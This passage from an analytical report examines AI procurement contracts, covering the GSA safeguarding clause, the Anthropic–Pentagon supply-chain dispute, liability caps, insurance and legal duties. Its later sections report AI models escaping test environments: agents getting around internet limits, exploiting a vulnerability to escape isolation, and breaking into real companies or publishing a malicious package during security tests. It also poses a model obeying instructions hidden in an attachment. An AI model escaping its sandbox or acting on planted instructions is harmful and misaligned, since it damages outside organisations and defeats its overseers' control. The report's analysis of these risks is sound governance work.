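This makes sense for privacy but leaves a gap in safety. Suppose the claims vendor downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, and runs it on its own servers. The developer never sees a claim, so the clause gives it no duties, even though how it trained the model largely determines whether the model obeys hidden instructions. If the developer finds a new weakness, it doesn't have to tell the vendor. The agency could at least require the vendor to follow the developer's public warnings and pass on any relevant ones within a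 day.

The clause does help with oversight. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a model which works in intermediate steps must provide the government with a summary of the steps it records, but need not explain its internal reasoning. For the claims agency, such a summary would show which files the model opened but might not show why.

### Objections from vendors and civil-liberties groups

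Contractors objected most strongly to the March draft. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists complaints about its broad scope, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence and GSA's informal way of making rules. The June draft addressed several of these complaints. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

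Other objections concerned what a supplier can control. The software industry group BSA argued that most companies providing services built on a language model probably could not comply, and that the clause should cover only companies running custom systems for the government. ACT (2026) objected to absolute wording about "material change" and wanted a risk-based standard and a defined period to fix problems before termination. It also warned that the bias rules might apply to ordinary, good-faith choices of training data.

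GSA accepted much of this. At a public session in July, speakers asked GSA to exclude logs from the government's data and to replace its examples of sensitive usage information with a functional test, according to a summary by Alston & Bird. The final text does both. It also adopts the principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Nvidia's Bruce Andrews put it.

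The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial terms, including its policies, wherever they conflict, and this complaint remains largely unanswered. A vendor that sells one service to thousands of customers can fairly object to separate rules for one of them. But a public buyer has an equally good reason not to depend on the vendor's standard terms, because vendors can change them at will.

EPIC and three other civil-liberties groups called the bias principles ill-defined and asked GSA to drop them, and GSA largely did. The ban on refusals raises another civil-liberties concern because it would leave the law as the main limit on what an agency may do with a model. A use can be lawful only because legislators have not yet addressed the technology. Vendors' policies fill some of these gaps, but the people who write them are unelected.

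### Terms that bind the buyer

The vendor can't keep the claims model safe by itself, because its safety case assumes that staff approve certain actions and that the database returns only linked records. A fair contract would forbid the agency to remove these controls without a new test and require it to report attacks promptly. If the agency gives the model access to tax records and the model misuses them, the vendor has a good argument that it was not responsible for the failure.

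A use limit goes further, because it forbids a use even if the model could do it well. Suppose a new minister wants to use the claims model to pick out claimants for another department to investigate. The law allows this, but the vendor objects. The agency can decide for itself if its licence covers "any lawful purpose", but it needs the vendor to agree to a change if the licence covers only handling claims. The wording of the licence therefore determines who decides about uses that the contract doesn't mention, which Grossman and Hart, writing about assets, called residual rights of control.

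The vendor can enforce a limit by complaining and eventually ending the contract, which is slow and leaves time for argument. It can also build the limit into the model or its filters, so that the model refuses immediately. The second way is much more effective, and it became the central issue in the Anthropic case.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's four prototype vendors, first supplied its Claude models under a usage policy written for government. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September 2025 insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

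On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in defence work either, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

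The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The statute in that case required a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that a company enforcing its contractual limits in good faith did not fit the definition. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, as The Vanguard USA reports.

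On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court also relied on the fact that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and on a disagreement between the two sides about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded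 Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

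Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling could reach every government contractor. Its main complaint was that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then.

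The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because the statutes define the risk differently. But the appeals court's reasoning is awkward for vendors, because the court treated refusals that came from training as grounds for exclusion, and the March GSA draft had seemed to exempt those refusals.

Civilian buyers have a milder tool. Mondaq's *GSA Introduces New Provision And Clause On Supply Chain Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes terms, announced in July 2026, that let GSA remove a product or end a contract if a supply-chain risk can't reasonably be mitigated. The terms define relevant information to include a product's "functionality and features", which could arguably include a model's refusals. GSA describes a notice and mitigation process before any corrective action, which gives a vendor some chance to negotiate.

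### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Anthropic dispute reached a crisis. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published at the end of February 2026, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and stated three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It keeps control of its safeguards, runs the models in the cloud, and involves its own security-cleared staff. In March the parties added that the department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from companies.

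As written, these red lines resemble Anthropic's two restrictions. The main difference is that OpenAI's contract ties them largely to existing law and department policy. For instance, the term on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or policy requires human control. An arbitrator can consult those rules, but the red lines add little where no rule exists. The word "intentionally" could also allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

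OpenAI's control of its safeguards may therefore matter more than the contract's wording, because the model can refuse a request that crosses a red line without anyone going to court. But OpenAI then faces the same objection as Anthropic, since the appeals court considered what a supplier does to its model, not why. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement so far, though a later secretary might not, particularly as somebody in the department had wanted models with "minimal refusal rates".

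### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control and reliability. Voters choose the government, and courts and Congress can check it, while a company answers to its owners. A commander also has to know beforehand whether a system will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling, saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

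The vendor argues that it knows better than anyone where its model fails, and that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider wrong. The law may also permit uses that lawmakers never anticipated, such as having an AI model read purchased records on millions of people. A buyer that dislikes a vendor's limits can usually go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had agreements with three other frontier developers. Excluding a vendor from the whole defence supply chain goes well beyond declining to buy from it.

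It helps to separate limits based on reliability from limits based on values. A vendor that says its model picks targets too inaccurately is making a technical claim that tests can support or refute, and the buyer should need strong evidence to override it. An objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on whether the model works. The vendor can fairly refuse to sign over such an objection, but the buyer should not first learn of it in the middle of an operation.

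Version pinning and notice periods would have addressed part of the Pentagon's concern. If the parties list the model's refusals at acceptance, and the vendor can't add to them without notice, the buyer knows what the model will refuse. These terms would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon also objected to refusals it already knew about.

The claims agency could write the permitted uses into the contract, require both sides to agree to any new use, and attach a tested list of what the model refuses. The vendor would keep control of the safeguards behind that list but would need the agency's consent to weaken them. If the two sides couldn't agree on a new use, either could leave after the six months of overlap.

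### When the vendor stops for safety

A vendor may also stop work because its own tests raise concerns. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got around limits on its internet access, and Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

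These reports do not describe any customer's contract. But a buyer whose project depended on a paused model would have had a late delivery, and one whose contract named GPT-6.1 Astra would have had none. No published AI contract appears to settle whether a vendor's safety pause excuses the delay, or who pays for it. The GSA clause covers suspension by the government and emergency changes by the vendor, neither of which is a safety pause.

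General contract terms give the vendor little protection. The standard US clause for commercial purchases excuses a failure if its cause, such as a flood, was beyond the contractor's reasonable control and not its fault. A vendor that chooses to stop after finding a flaw in its own model will have difficulty meeting those conditions.

Penalties for delay can discourage the caution the buyer wants. Suppose the claims vendor finds a possible flaw that would take eight weeks to investigate. Idle staff and chips would cost the vendor $0.2 million, and the contract deducts $0.1 million for each week of delay, so pausing would cost it $1 million. If it carries on, there is a 10% chance of a serious failure that would cost the vendor $3 million and the agency $20 million. The vendor's expected loss from carrying on is $0.3 million, which is less than the cost of pausing, so it carries on even though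 the agency's expected loss is $2 million. Without the deductions, pausing would cost the vendor only $0.2 million, and it would pause.

But a vendor that is eight weeks late for ordinary reasons could save $0.8 million by calling the delay a safety pause. The agency should therefore require the vendor to declare the pause within two days of stopping, describe the evidence, and show it to the independent assessor. The assessor would decide only whether a reasonable developer might have stopped, not whether the flaw turned out to be real. If the flaw is in the base model, the agency can also ask whether the vendor has stopped supplying that model to others. A company that holds back its own product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is unlikely to be inventing the problem.

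Each side could bear its own costs during an accepted pause. The vendor would get more time and pay no deductions but earn no extra fee, and the agency would keep its old claims process running. The $6 million safety line can pay for the investigation. The vendor should be excused whether or not it caused the flaw. Otherwise the vendor's lawyers will treat every pause as an admission of fault and advise against pausing. The parties can argue about fault separately.

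After a pause of perhaps six months, the agency should be able to end the contract, pay for the stages it has accepted, and keep the test tasks and findings. It could instead take a version that is built on an older model and passes the same tests. Keeping that option open is another good reason not to name an unreleased model in the contract.

Stopping a model already in use is harder, because the 200,000 tasks it handles each month must be done another way. The vendor should first switch off the dangerous tool or return to an earlier accepted version, and stop the whole model only if neither is enough. At the claims agency, stopping the whole model would cause overtime and late payments but wouldn't endanger anyone, so it is reasonable to give the vendor the right to order it. Where stopping would endanger people, as in a hospital or a military operation, a named official of the buyer should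 be able to keep the model running for a short, fixed period after reading the vendor's warning and accepting the risk in writing.

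## Warranties, liability and legal duties

Suppose that, eighteen months after acceptance, the claims model follows an instruction hidden in an attachment and sends thousands of medical files to a stranger before anyone stops it. The agency has to notify the claimants, go back to handling claims by hand, and answer lawsuits. The contract determines how much of this cost the agency can recover from the vendor, but some legal duties stay with the agency regardless of the contract's terms.

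### What each remedy covers

A warranty is a promise that something is true, or will stay true for a stated period. If the promise proves false, the vendor must fix the problem or pay damages. The claims vendor could warrant for two years that its model will attempt no more than 200 unauthorised actions a month, and promise free repairs if it attempts more. But the vendor may not know how to repair such a fault, so the contract needs a second remedy, such as repayment. If the agency expected to use its $28 million build for five years and has to stop using it after two, the vendor could repay three-fifths of the price, or $16.8 million.

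In their notes on copyright claims, Bridge and colleagues warn that a refund is often inadequate for a customer that has built its systems around the AI. Terminating the contract stops further payments but doesn't help anyone whose file has already leaked.

An indemnity covers claims by outsiders. If a claimant sues the agency over a leaked file, a vendor that has given a suitable indemnity defends the case and pays the damages. A liability cap limits how much a party can be made to pay under the contract. Insurance helps ensure that the vendor can pay, without changing what it owes.

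### What published terms offer

Vendors' standard terms provide little of this. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | Matches its documentation in all material respects |
| Outsiders' claims that the vendor covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
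| Cap on most other claims | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence or a breach of confidentiality |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes an August 2026 copy of OpenAI's terms that still excluded indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms* quotes a 12-month cap from Cohere, another developer. Three companies' terms for ordinary access may not represent the market, and a buyer spending $40 million can negotiate, but the vendor's lawyers will probably start from something similar.

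Under these terms, the agency would recover very little after the leak. The indemnities cover copyright and similar claims, but not a claimant's lawsuit over a medical file. Anthropic's customers must also defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customers supplied, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law. This duty could well cover the claimant's lawsuit, so the agency might have to pay for the vendor's defence as well as its own. US federal agencies generally can't sign such an open-ended indemnity.

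A 12-month cap also shrinks after delivery. If the agency has paid for the build and now pays $2.4 million a year to run the model, the cap eighteen months after acceptance is $2.4 million, not $40 million. The agency should state the cap as a fixed sum or as a multiple of the whole contract price.

A vendor's liability can also depend on how the product is labelled. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which its *Service Terms* define to include alpha, preview and early-access services. A vendor could plausibly give a commissioned prototype any of these labels. The agency's contract should say that no such exclusion applies to anything the agency has accepted and used on real claims.

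OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation. If the agency attaches the acceptance limits and the list of authorised records to the contract as documentation, the promise covers them too. Bridge and colleagues go further, with warranties that outputs will be materially accurate and that errors will stay below an agreed rate. Their clauses still make the customer responsible for how it uses the outputs, except where the vendor's breach causes the harm, so without a precise warranty the buyer often has no claim.

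### What a cap does to the vendor's incentives

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the claims model causes $500 million of harm, for example through a very large leak. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If the contract caps liability at the $40 million price, the vendor's expected payment is $0.4 million a year.

Now suppose extra safety work would cost $2 million and halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm in the first year by $2.5 million, so it is worth doing. But it would reduce the vendor's expected payments by only $0.2 million, so liability alone gives the vendor no reason to do it.

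If the work reduces the chance of harm by *r* and costs *c*, the vendor gains from doing it only if *r* times the cap is at least *c*. Here *r* is 0.005, so the cap would have to be at least $400 million, ten times the price. If the protection and the vendor's liability both last five years, the required cap falls to $80 million, ignoring interest. If the agency could prove the vendor's responsibility in only half of cases, it rises to $160 million.

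A liability cap is also worth no more than the vendor can pay. The smaller firm with $60 million of yearly revenue might sign a contract with a $400 million cap because it would go bankrupt long before paying that much. A frontier developer could pay, so it would take such a clause more seriously.

Vendors object that unlimited liability would drive them out of the market, and on these figures they have a good case. A vendor with no cap would do the safety work but would still expect to pay $2.5 million a year. Over five years that is $12.5 million, more than twice the $6 million profit it would make if the project cost $34 million. It would have to raise its price or decline the contract. If fifty agencies used the same base model and one flaw harmed all of them, total liability could reach $25 billion.

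Making the vendor fully liable can also make the buyer careless. An agency that expects the vendor to pay for every leak has less reason to keep paying staff to approve disclosures, so the agency should bear part of any loss its own controls could have prevented.

A higher cap for a few named harms is a reasonable compromise. The agency could keep the general cap at $40 million and set a separate cap of $100 million, lasting five years, for leaked records. The safety work would then save the vendor more than it costs, by reducing expected payments from $5 million to $2.5 million. There should be no cap for deliberate concealment, such as withholding a bad test result. OpenAI's published terms already lift its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

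The agency can often buy the safety work directly. Spending $2 million of its $6 million safety budget prevents $2.5 million of expected harm in the first year alone, without anyone having to win a lawsuit. Liability is more useful for precautions that the agency doesn't know enough to ask for.

### Insurance

Insurance makes a higher cap more credible, especially for a small vendor. Its effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. At a 1% yearly risk, $100 million of cover costs about $1 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer checks the safety work and halves the premium, the vendor saves $2.5 million over five years, which gives it a reason to do the work. An insurer that can't tell careful vendors from careless ones charges them all the same, so insured vendors have even less reason to spend money on safety.

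Insurers have little loss history from which to price AI agents, and like vendors, they worry that one flaw could harm many customers. Some have begun to exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Policies for professional errors and for cyberattacks have their own wording, and either may matter more than general liability policies when records are leaked.

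The usual one-page certificate of insurance may not show that the policy has an AI exclusion. The agency should ask for the full policy and any amendments, and require the vendor to report within days if the insurer cancels the policy or adds such an exclusion.

### The Irregular tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests run with Irregular, an Israeli testing company. These incidents show how hard it can be to divide responsibility when a developer's model runs in a contractor's test environment.

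Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic's Claude models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but in fact it did. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

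Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search that found a fourth incident in a test built by the same contractor.

Anthropic attributes the internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says that both sides could have checked the connections and watched the logs more closely. It is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of legal liability. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training, though it says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal.

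Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed its model to reach the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred to a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular and to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Google blamed a bug in the test environment. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not see the incidents as misalignment, because its model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google also thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure, since they had not harmed the companies.

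The contractor Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and attributes the choice of a real company's name to "human oversight". It also says that in a handful of runs, models targeted the real site without being told to. It plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent further misunderstandings.

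Irregular regards the four developers' disclosures as one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that they are therefore more about managing suppliers than about four developers losing control of their models. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was different because the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment. None of these accounts covers what the developers' contracts with Irregular required or who will pay the affected organisations.

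The claims agency should take this seriously because it plans to hire its own testers to attack the model, which would make it their customer, as the developers were. An outside company whose database the model copied would have no contract with the agency, the vendor or the testers. It could sue any of them it thought was at fault, and their contracts would determine only who reimbursed whom.

All three should therefore sign a short plan before each test. The vendor would confirm what the model's instructions say about internet access, and the tester would check that the network matches them by trying to reach an outside address and recording the result. The tester would also check every fictional name against real websites on the day of the test. Irregular checked the name when it built its test but missed the real site. The plan should name one person who watches the logs and can stop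 the test, and another who contacts anyone affected.

Each party could be liable for failures in what it had confirmed. But a tester whose liability is capped at its $60,000 fee would cover very little of the loss from a serious break-in, and if the contract made it liable for the whole loss, the agency would probably find no one to do the testing. The tester therefore needs insurance, or the agency and the vendor have to agree on how to share the rest of the loss.

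### Duties that a contract cannot move

A contract that assigns compliance work or its cost to one party doesn't change whom the law holds responsible. Even Bridge and colleagues, who write for buyers, leave it to customers to ensure that their use of the AI is lawful.

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the "provider". A company or public body that has an AI system or general-purpose model developed counts as a provider if it places the product on the market under its own name. For a system, putting it into service under that name is also enough, even if only for the body's own use. A European version of the claims agency could therefore be the provider of a system that the vendor built. If the system assessed people's eligibility for public benefits, it would probably count as high-risk, and the agency would have to ensure it had the required risk management, documentation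 and human oversight.

Under Article 25, a buyer that starts out only as a user becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The new minister who wants the claims model to pick out people for investigation could cause such a change without altering any code. The agency should check its legal status whenever it asks the vendor to agree to a new use.

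Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A vendor that has refused to disclose its methods will find it harder to refuse this help, because the agency cannot lawfully do without it. The requirement exempts many free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

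California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that commissions such a model could arguably have initiated its training, even though the vendor did the work. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law seems not to cover public agencies, because its definition of "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies.

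New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, applied to a person who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. That wording fitted the vendor better than a customer that had ordered the training. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. A company that commissions a model from scratch should get legal advice on both laws before assuming that only the vendor is the developer. The contract can require the vendor to prepare the required reports, but if they are missing, a regulator can still pursue the buyer if the law counts it as a developer.

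### False claims for payment

A vendor that sells to the US government faces another liability outside the contract, under the False Claims Act. If it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, it can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An invoice can be a false claim if the vendor has broken a requirement that matters to payment and hides the fact.

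The White House memorandum on truth-seeking and neutral models labels its requirements material to payment, which brings the False Claims Act into AI contracts. A commentary published by Mondaq on the March draft of the GSA clause traces the label's importance to *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), in which the Supreme Court considered whether the government would have refused to pay had it known of the breach. The label seems designed to show that it would have. The court also held that such a label is not enough on its own, and a vendor can argue that a breach didn't matter to officials if they kept paying after learning of it.

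Employees can sue on the government's behalf and share in the proceeds. According to Mondaq, people brought 1,297 new such cases in the 2025 fiscal year. An engineer who sees colleagues delete logs therefore has a financial reason to report it, which can help the buyer learn about conduct it can't observe.

Suppose the claims vendor certifies on each monthly invoice that it keeps complete logs, but stops keeping them to save money and sends ten more invoices. If the missing logs reduce the value of the service by $0.5 million, the vendor could owe three times that, $1.5 million, plus a penalty for each of the ten invoices. The contract's liability cap would probably not limit this, because the claim rests on a statute. A state agency using only state money would need a similar state law.

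Honest vendors risk certifying something they can't check. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm has to answer for the developer whose model it uses, although it has only that developer's standard online terms. GSA's final clause puts fewer duties on such suppliers, but any certificate about another company's training carries the same risk.

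If the agency labelled its vague scope clause material to payment, the vendor would have to decide before every invoice whether some doubtful action had broken the clause, and careful firms might decline to bid. The agency should instead attach the label to a few facts that the vendor can establish, such as complete logs, an accurate list of components and full disclosure of test results. A vendor that avoided looking at its own logs could then be liable for deliberate ignorance, which the penalties for concealed breaches do not cover.
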